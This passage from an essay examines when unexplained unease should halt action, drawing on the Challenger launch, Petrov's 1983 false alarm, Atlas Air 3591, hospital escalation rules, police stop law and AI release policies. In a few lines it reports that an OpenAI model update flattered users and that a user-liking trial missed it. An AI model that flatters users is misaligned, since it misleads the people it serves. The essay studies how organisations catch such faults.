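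### The Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger could explain their concern but couldn't quantify it. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). That evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below that temperature.

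*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, includes their testimony. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that a ring has to seal its joint within a fraction of a second after ignition, while the pressure is opening a gap between the metal parts. He compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring failed within 0.17 seconds, a second, backup ring would probably hold. Between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds the backup was less likely to hold, and after 0.33 seconds it would probably fail too. Boisjoly feared that the cold would slow the first ring so much that the backup would no longer work.

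When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, recalls that NASA asked several times, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. His evidence looked like this:

| Flight or test | Ring temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight in January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Jet-black soot past the first ring, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees |
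| Flight in October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Some soot, but less and not as black |
| Four ground-test motors | 47–52°F (8–11°C) | No leak, but workers had repaired the putty in the joints |
| Gas tests in a metal block | 30°F (−1°C) | No leak, but the block couldn't bend as a real joint does |
| Challenger forecast | 29°F (−2°C) | Unknown |

Someone on the call objected that the October flight had leaked at room temperature, so cold couldn't be the explanation. Boisjoly, who had inspected the parts, replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. Two leaking flights were too few to estimate the risk at 53°F, let alone at 29°F.

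Boisjoly mainly worried that a cold ring would move too slowly, but the managers' numbers were about erosion. Tests had shown that a ring could still seal after losing about three times as much material as the January 1985 flight had burned away.

Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing launch rules. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, a failure rate of about 12% per flight would still produce 24 straight successes 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.117)²⁴ ≈ 0.05. The record was therefore too short to rule out a serious danger, and it included no flight as cold as this one.

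Another NASA official, George Hardy, said Thiokol's advice appalled him, though he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, then told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives decided without the engineers to recommend launching.

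Contractors normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe. Lund testified that they were trying that evening to show that it was unsafe. He said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the joints held even on the flight that failed.

A delay could be justified without such proof. Suppose each of the six joints had an independent one-in-six chance of failing. A prediction that a particular joint would fail would usually be wrong, but the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%.

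Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The two officials above the project managers in the launch decision did not know about the argument. At about 5 a.m., Mulloy had told the director of his NASA centre that Thiokol's concern about the cold had been settled in favour of launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people in charge would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

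The witnesses remembered the evening differently. After the first call, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while another thought it was only raising questions. Hardy said that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking and that nobody objected when a manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly said he had already given his view, and he accepted that managers were entitled to decide.

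Thiokol's advice also sounded more drastic to NASA than a request for a short delay. Mulloy feared that a new 53°F rule might prevent a launch until April. But NASA had called off a launch that same day because of crosswinds, so a short delay was routine. The two sides could have agreed to wait for warmer weather without agreeing on a permanent limit.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from satellites watching American missile fields. The computers reported one launch, then four more. Petrov distrusted the alarm and decided it was false, and no missiles came. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite probably detected sunlight that high clouds over Montana reflected toward it when the sun,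 clouds and satellite lined up.

Petrov gave a reason for his unease, though people often tell this as a story about intuition. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes him telling The Washington Post in 1999, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." He went on to say that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that he also doubted the alert because he didn't entirely trust the new satellite system and because radar on the ground hadn't confirmed the launches. *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that the small number of missiles was his main reason.

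That reason could outweigh a very confident alarm. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would start with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 50. Petrov's belief about American strategy was less certain than a broken leg, but he could state it and a colleague could question it.

The absence of missiles on radar was weaker evidence at first. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so for the first 15 minutes the radars would have shown nothing even during a real attack. It is unclear how long Petrov waited before deciding.

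The computer's confidence was hard to interpret too. Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Nobody could have checked that rating against real attacks, because there had never been one. Petrov also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks so easily.

Accounts differ about what he did next. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". In a 2004 interview in Maine's Sun Journal, he said he called his superiors and told them firmly that it was a false alarm. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches, but also that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. Telling headquarters there was no attack was closer to an override than to a pause.

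Petrov seems to have reported more certainty than he felt. In 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and by 2013 he thought the odds had been 50-50. There were also other safeguards after him. His centre passed confirmed warnings to a higher command, and Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically. Soviet leaders probably wouldn't have launched missiles because of a satellite warning alone.

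A record from that night might have settled some of these questions, but Petrov did not fill in his logbook during the alarm, and his superiors reprimanded him for it. He then kept silent for ten years, so his descriptions of the gut feeling come from long after he knew he had been right.

Sweeney recounts an earlier false alarm, on 5 October 1960, when American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a huge Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. That was a plain reason to doubt the report, so doubting it may have required little intuition.

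### Atlas Air flight 3591

On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon was descending towards Houston on autopilot. The first officer was flying while the captain handled the radio and set up the approach. At about 6,300 feet, the aircraft switched into go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, concludes that turbulence probably knocked the first officer's wrist or watch against the go-around switch.

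The engines sped up and the nose rose to about 4 degrees above the horizon. Within seconds, the first officer began pushing the nose down. He cried "we're stalling", meaning that the wings were losing lift, but the aircraft's speed and pitch were nowhere near a stall and no stall warning had sounded. The aircraft crashed into a marsh 32 seconds after the mode changed, killing the two pilots and a third pilot travelling as a passenger.

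The NTSB thinks he probably experienced a somatogravic illusion, in which a pilot mistakes acceleration for a rising nose. The balance organs in the inner ear can't distinguish the two. When an aircraft in level flight accelerates forward at a rate a, the direction that feels like "down" tilts backwards by an angle θ, where

tan θ = a/g

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An acceleration of 0.2g therefore feels like a nose raised by about 11 degrees. Normally the pilot can see the horizon and ignore the feeling, but this aircraft was probably in cloud.

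Pushing the nose down makes the illusion worse. As the aircraft starts to drop, the seat presses less firmly against the pilot, so the forward acceleration accounts for more of what he feels. If the seat's upward push falls to 0.4g while the forward acceleration stays at 0.2g, the apparent tilt grows from 11 to about 27 degrees. The first officer may have felt that he was tumbling backwards. By acting on his hunch, he produced sensations that seemed to confirm it, much as Hogarth's physician spread typhoid while checking for it.

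Flying in cloud depends on trusting the instruments and disregarding bodily sensations. A pilot who accelerates in cloud may feel the nose rise whether or not it is rising, so the feeling is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A second pilot's agreement would add little, because the acceleration would mislead him in the same way. The attitude display shows directly whether the nose is up or down.

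The first officer was nevertheless right to sense that something had changed. The aircraft had stopped descending when neither pilot expected it to, and they could have seen why from the letters "GA" on their displays. Under Atlas Air's procedures, pilots were supposed to check for signs of a stall before reacting to one, and to disconnect automation that was doing something they didn't want. They had no time for a discussion, but looking at the instruments would have taken a second or two.

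Other failures contributed to the crash. The first officer had a long history of reacting impulsively to surprises in training, and he had concealed some of it from the airline. The captain took hold of his own controls about 15 seconds after the mode changed but never announced that he was taking over, so the two men worked against each other for a while. The evidence for the illusion is indirect. With no cockpit camera to show where the first officer was looking, the NTSB inferred the illusion mainly because his movements matched the aircraft's acceleration. The report is better evidence of how such a feeling can mislead a pilot than of how often a calm, capable one would give in to it.

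### What incident reports can and can't show

The four incidents suggest checking what a number measures before using it to dismiss someone's unease. OpenAI's trial measured whether users liked the update, which was a poor test for flattery. Thiokol's managers had a margin for erosion, but the engineers were worried about timing. The Soviet satellites detected bright infrared light, which could come from a missile or a cloud. In the Atlas aircraft, however, the instruments measured speed and pitch, which were exactly what the first officer was worried about, and they were working.

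The reports also show how a warning can weaken as people pass it up an organisation, even if no one hides it. At Thiokol, the engineers opposed the launch, their managers called the data inconclusive, and the director of the NASA centre heard only that a concern had been raised and resolved. An executive told that a concern has been resolved could ask whether the person who raised it agrees.

But these reports, like the interviews with fire officers, can't show how often unease is right, because the outcome determines which cases people investigate. After a disaster, investigators look for ignored warnings, and in a large organisation they will usually find one. Suppose 20 engineers each feel uneasy before one launch in ten, independently of each other and of the real danger. At least one will be uneasy before 88% of launches, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Inquiries would find an ignored warning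 after nearly nine accidents in ten, even though the engineers' unease did not predict accidents.

Widespread unease is harder to explain this way. Boisjoly testified that, as far as he knew, Thiokol's first recommendation against launching was unanimous. But people who work together share data and influence one another, so ten worried engineers should count for less than ten independent warnings.

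An engineer whose warning prevents an accident can look wrong, as can a nurse whose pause saves a patient, because the harm they feared never happens. If NASA had waited for a warm day and Challenger had flown safely, Boisjoly might have come to be seen as too cautious, and no commission would have recorded his unease.

Hindsight can also make a remembered feeling seem stronger and more specific than it was, so it matters when someone first recorded it.

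| Incident | Earliest evidence of the feeling | Did it exist before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Staff messages about sycophancy | Yes, but the public knows of them only from later interviews |
| Challenger | The engineers' charts and Boisjoly's notebook | Yes |
| Petrov's alarm | Press interviews from the 1990s onwards | No |
| Atlas Air 3591 | Cockpit voice recording | Yes, but it captured his words and not his sensations |

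Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that night, "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe." The entry is good evidence that he was worried, but not that he foresaw what would happen. He recalls telling colleagues the next morning that he hoped the seals would come back almost burned through, so that someone would finally stop the flights. Thiokol's propellant experts had expected any leak to destroy the boosters at ignition. When the shuttle cleared the tower, an engineer beside Boisjoly whispered that they had dodged a bullet.

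Documents don't settle every question either. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified files to reconstruct another set of false missile warnings, but notes that the accounts still differ.

The NTSB searched for other cases in which a pilot had accidentally activated the go-around mode on a Boeing 767 and found none. It concluded that such events may be rare and are typically harmless. But the search didn't show how many pilots have felt a false climb in cloud, checked their instruments and flown on without telling anyone.

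OpenAI could collect better evidence about its testers. Five major updates in a year are too few to measure a likelihood ratio, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions for the April update alone. Testers could record whether each version they try feels wrong before they see any scores. The company could then test each one for sycophancy and other faults, including versions that nobody worried about and versions it never released.

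## Procedures that decide what unease may do

Some organisations have written rules for what must happen when someone feels uneasy, and these differ mainly in how much the feeling can trigger by itself. In many hospitals, a worried nurse can summon help without giving a reason, and one research group has built software that infers nurses' worry from their charting. Some project teams use exercises that help people state reasons for their unease. American courts don't accept a police officer's hunch as grounds for stopping someone in the street.

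### Worry as a reason to call for help

Australian hospitals set up some of the first rapid response teams around 1990. The criteria for calling a team included limits for pulse, breathing, blood pressure and consciousness, and many hospitals added a criterion such as "staff member is worried". This lets a nurse call the team to the bedside even when every reading is normal. Her unease causes a pause, and the team decides whether to change the treatment.

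The evidence that these teams save lives is mixed. The MERIT trial (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or continue as before. Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was about the same in both groups. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't isolate the effect of the worry line. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, note that nurses often call a team because they are concerned, but that the evidence for acting on their concern has long been classed only as expert opinion.

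England's Martha's Rule gives patients and families a similar right. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had said she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under the rule, staff must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also ask a different team for a review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026.

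| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Other calls for each one about deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) | 0.7 |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) | 2.4 |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) | 4.0 |

In 3,340 of the calls in the last column, the caller had raised a clinical concern other than deterioration, such as a late medicine or a delayed test. Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. The remaining 1,832 led to no change.

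Some of these callers were worried about a patient whose early warning score was too low to trigger a review. English hospitals calculate this score by adding up points for vital signs. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. The score was too low to trigger a review in 1,816 cases (81%), yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls (69%) led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

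The 69% excludes the 6,881 calls in the same ten months that reviewers decided were not about deterioration. If all of those also involved low scores, only about 14% of the calls that contradicted the score led to changed care for deterioration, so the true figure is between 14% and 69%. On the invented surgical ward, a 5% risk of collapse was enough to justify a pause, but a change in treatment is often much less serious than a collapse. The reviewers also knew that somebody was worried when they chose the treatment, and many callers probably had reasons they could state. An early warning score is also a simple points total, so a low score is weaker evidence that a patient is safe than a calibrated risk estimate of 2%. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration.

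Nobody yet knows whether the rule prevents harm overall. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a study by England's public funder of health research, lists this as an open question.

The burden on hospitals has been light so far. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of five to six each. Black Country Radio's *Martha's Rule to be extended to A&E departments in England* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026. The NHS plans to extend Martha's Rule to emergency departments by March 2028, after a pilot in which seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in eight months.

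But the share of calls about deterioration has fallen from 46% before June 2025 to 26% since then. NHS England changed its outcome categories that month, which may explain part of the fall. An anonymous nurse gives another possible reason in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). For years, the nurse's hospital ran a similar helpline that took five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried that a patient was getting worse. As Martha's Rule became better known, more people called about complaints and waiting times. One nurse's account is weak evidence for the whole country, but it fits the national figures.

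A right to call also helps only those who know about it and feel able to use it. An independent evaluation described in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) found that 32% of the public had heard of the rule, and that people with higher education were four times as likely to know of it. Isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who struggle with English face particular barriers. Hierarchy can be a barrier for staff. Martha's parents see the 1,000 or so calls from trained staff as evidence that hierarchy, and some doctors' resistance to being challenged, still affect care every day.

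### Challenging a captain

Airlines have the same problem with hierarchy. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents to which the crew's actions had contributed. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The review didn't count the flights on which nobody challenged a mistake and no accident followed, so it can't show how often a challenge would have helped.

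Airlines now teach first officers to challenge a captain in steps. In a version called PACE, the first officer asks a question (probe), points out what looks wrong (alert), objects to the plan (challenge) and finally gives an emergency warning. Another version, CUS, which hospitals have also adopted, gives people three phrases to use in turn: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". A person can say the first two without knowing what is wrong.

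The early steps take seconds, so a false alarm does little harm. Taking control of the aircraft is much more dangerous, because two pilots may work against each other, as they did on the Atlas Air flight.

Many airlines also let either pilot call for a go-around during a landing approach. The other pilot has to comply and can argue afterwards. This veto requires no reasons, which is tolerable because the crew can usually try again within minutes. But pilots often don't use this power even when they have a clear reason to. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, found that crews went on to land after about 97% of the approaches that broke their airline's own limits for speed, height or descent. A first officer with only a bad feeling would presumably find it even harder to speak up.

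### Worry as an input to a model

The CONCERN early warning system takes account of a nurse's worry without her having to speak up. It treats extra charting as a sign that she is worried, perhaps because the patient's blood pressure takes longer to recover after she turns him, or because he is a little less alert than usual. CONCERN uses the pattern of entries from the past 24 hours to estimate the risk of deterioration in the next 24. Everyone on the care team sees a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, updated every hour. The icon doesn't interrupt them or require a response.

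Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year in each of two American health systems, and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to see the icon and 37 to continue with usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. In the units with CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower (95% interval 22% to 47%), and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. The paper also reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, although its ratio for length of stay, 0.914, corresponds to 8.6%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%.

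According to the preprint of the trial, 181 of 33,024 stays with CONCERN ended in a death that counted, against 265 of 27,869 with usual care, or about 5.5 and 9.5 deaths per 1,000 stays. However, a death counted only if it was the first bad event of the stay. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the analysis included the transfer but not the death. Because CONCERN increased those transfers, it may have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them.

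A later analysis is partly reassuring on this point. The research team's website, Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, summarises a comparison of 1,013 hospital stays that included an unexpected transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care. Patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die in hospital than those from other wards. But the death rate after transfer would also fall if CONCERN led staff to transfer patients who were less ill. A count of all deaths in each group, whether or not the patients had been transferred, would be more convincing.

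The extra transfers are also the trial's closest measure of false alarms. Some were probably early rescues and others unnecessary, but the trial data don't show which were which.

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it did not test a nurse's unease against a confident model. It also can't show that worry was what helped patients. A coloured icon based on vital signs alone, on the same screen, might have saved some of the same patients by drawing attention to them. Researchers would need a third group of units with such an icon to find out.

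Inferring worry from charts has a clear advantage over a helpline because it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to call or on how well the patient speaks English. In another follow-up that Columbia University summarises, the risk of death fell more for patients whose main language wasn't English than for other patients. These patients may find it harder to raise the alarm themselves, though a single after-the-fact analysis can't establish that.

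Charting is still an imperfect measure of worry. The same research group found that charting varies between hospitals and over the course of a patient's stay. A nurse with too many patients may have no time to record her concern, so the icon could stay green on the shifts when patients are in most danger. And if nurses learn that extra entries turn the icon yellow, some will add them to get a doctor's attention.

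A nurse should also take her own charting into account when she reads CONCERN's icon. If it turns red because she has been checking a patient all afternoon, it partly reflects her own worry and isn't independent confirmation. If she is worried but has charted no more than usual, a green icon gives her little reason to relax.

### Turning unease into reasons

Klein's team drew out cues from firefighters by interviewing them years after the event. His premortem is meant to draw out such cues while a plan can still change. In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, he described the procedure. A team leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed disastrously, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone has been told to assume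 failure, a person with doubts can voice them without seeming disloyal.

On the invented ward, the doctor could take two minutes to ask the nurse to imagine that the man has collapsed by morning and to describe what happened. If she answers that his abdomen had gone hard, someone can examine it and may find a physical sign that supports her unease.

The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But the experiment measured the explanations people produced, and didn't check whether they were correct. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Premortems lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its pros and cons, but that is an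 improvement only if the plan was worse than people had thought.

A team can also think of ways for any plan to fail, even a good one, so the number of reasons it lists isn't evidence of danger, and someone has to spend time checking them. If a nurse can't think of a reason, that doesn't show that the man is safe. A doctor who takes unease seriously only when a premortem produces a reason for it will dismiss some feelings that were right.

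### When a hunch is not enough

American law requires the police to pass a test of this kind. In October 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. He had been a policeman for 39 years but couldn't say exactly what had caught his attention. He later testified that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He kept watching while the men took turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them and a third man, patted them down and found two guns.

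In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the search. It ruled that an officer who stops someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and that a mere "hunch" has no weight. McFadden passed this test because his hunch had led him only to watch for ten minutes, which was in effect a pause. By the time he stopped anyone, he had facts a judge could examine. The rule therefore leaves officers free to act on a hunch in ways that don't intrude on anyone.

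One argument for the rule is that an officer's mistaken hunch harms someone else. An innocent man whom the police search on a hunch is humiliated or worse, whereas a patient whose nurse is wrong gets an extra examination. An officer may also be unable to tell a skilled hunch from a racial prejudice. Some of the bail judges became harsher, especially towards non-white defendants, after hearing an unrelated murder case. A judge also cannot question a feeling in court the way they can question a stated fact.

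When people state their reasons, others can also learn which reasons are reliable. After each stop, New York police officers had to fill in a form with boxes for their reasons. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Goel, Rao and Shroff used those forms to estimate, for each stop of a person suspected of carrying a weapon, how likely the police had been to find one. In more than 40% of the stops, the chance was below 1%. The police could have found most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to turn one up. Nobody could have worked this out from forms that recorded only that the officer was suspicious.

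The same forms show that people can satisfy a demand for reasons without having good ones. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge reviewed 4.4 million stops from 2004 to mid-2012 and found that the city had violated people's constitutional rights. On 42% of the forms, officers had ticked "furtive movements", a phrase vague enough to fit almost any hunch. They had frisked people in about 2.3 million of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks.

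Craig Lerner, a law professor, argued in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches* (2006) that the line between facts and intuitions rests on a mistaken view of how people think. He argued that the rule in practice rewards officers who are good at phrasing a hunch acceptably. The New York forms support his criticism of the rule, but they are poor evidence for trusting hunches instead, because the hunches behind those ticks were nearly always wrong.

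Requiring reasons can do more harm where unease is informative. The invented nurse flags 55 of every 1,000 patients scored at 2%, including six of the 20 who will deteriorate. Suppose her hospital stops accepting flags without a reason, and she can explain only a third of hers. If true and false alarms are equally hard to explain, she will now flag about 18 patients, including two who will deteriorate. With the earlier losses of 1 for a pause and 20 for a collapse, the net benefit of her flags falls from 65 to about 22. Requiring reasons helps only if fewer than one in 20 of the flags it removes would have been right.

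### What rules for AI require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and for sorting emergency patients by urgency. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

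These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to give a reason, so it allows overrides based on unexplained unease. But it only requires that an override be possible, not that an employer ask whether anyone is uneasy, record the answer or protect a person whose override turns out badly. An employer could comply with Article 14 and still discipline staff for every override they can't explain. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which may help, depending on how regulators interpret it. Ben Green's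 objection to oversight policies also applies, because people who have a legal power to override may not use it well.

The Act gives doubt much more power in one case, when a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block action by declining to confirm, even without an explanation. The Act allows exceptions for policing and border control where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. The rule also covers only reported matches, so it doesn't help an officer who feels sure that the system has missed someone.

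AI companies' published procedures for releasing models mostly depend on tests and thresholds. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch probably comes closest to giving a tester's unease formal standing. The promise doesn't specify how many testers have to be uneasy, whether they need reasons, or who decides if they disagree with the metrics. Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy by the company, but a tester who only thinks a new model seems wrong has no breach to report.

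A company could adapt the hospital rule at little expense. Any experienced tester who felt uneasy about a version could delay its launch for a fixed period, say three days, while people outside the launch team looked for the cause. The launch would then go ahead unless they found something.

### Alarm fatigue, misuse and keeping score

Any procedure that lets people raise an alarm can wear out those who have to respond. Drew and colleagues (2014) spent 31 days recording the alarms from patient monitors in intensive care units with 77 beds at a California hospital. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

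In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be real. This is a bad policy when a missed emergency does far more harm than a wasted response. About 11% of the invented nurse's flags are right. If doctors responded to a random 11% of her flags, they would on average reach fewer than one of the six patients she is right about.

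Worried people call far less often than monitors sound alarms. Five or six calls a month won't exhaust a hospital's staff, and most hospitals probably get too few calls. The risk of exhausting staff grows if a rule makes calling very easy, or if people start calling for other reasons, as the anonymous nurse describes.

People who don't have to give reasons can also act on ones they would rather not state. American trial lawyers have long had peremptory challenges, which let them reject a limited number of potential jurors without explanation. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended the practice partly because people form "sudden impressions and unaccountable prejudices" from someone's looks and gestures. Prosecutors used it to keep Black people off juries. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor must give a neutral reason if the circumstances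 suggest racial discrimination. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but warned that lawyers could easily make up such reasons. Arizona abolished peremptory challenges from 2022.

If a hospital or company lets unexplained unease cause only a short delay, it limits what a dishonest person can gain. The delay is temporary, unlike the rejection of a juror, which is final. A nurse who dislikes a surgeon could hold up his patient for two hours, but she couldn't keep the patient in a monitored bed all week. The hospital or company can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a nurse who becomes uneasy mostly about one surgeon's patients or near the end of her shift.

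Recording how often each person's flags prove right could reveal such patterns and show whose unease deserves most attention, but individual records are small. Suppose the useful nurse looks after 500 patients a year with a score of 2%. She will flag about 27 of them and be right about three on average. A colleague who flags 27 at random will usually be right about one or none, though about one such colleague in ten will be right about two or more. Roughly one useful nurse in five will also be right about no more than one patient that year, through bad luck, so a hospital that ignored everyone with a poor first year would ignore many of its best observers.

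How a hospital scores nurses' warnings also affects what they report. If it judges nurses by the share of their flags that turn out right, they will stop mentioning hunches that have only an 11% chance of being right, even though those are worth a pause. It would do better to ask for a rough probability and apply the Brier score, which gives a nurse the lowest expected penalty when she reports what she believes. She can then report a 10% chance that something is wrong without looking foolish when the patient recovers.

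Scores also need to cover the patients nobody flagged, because someone who never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Whoever judges a flag should note what the responders found at the time, so that a nurse doesn't lose credit when her call saves the patient.
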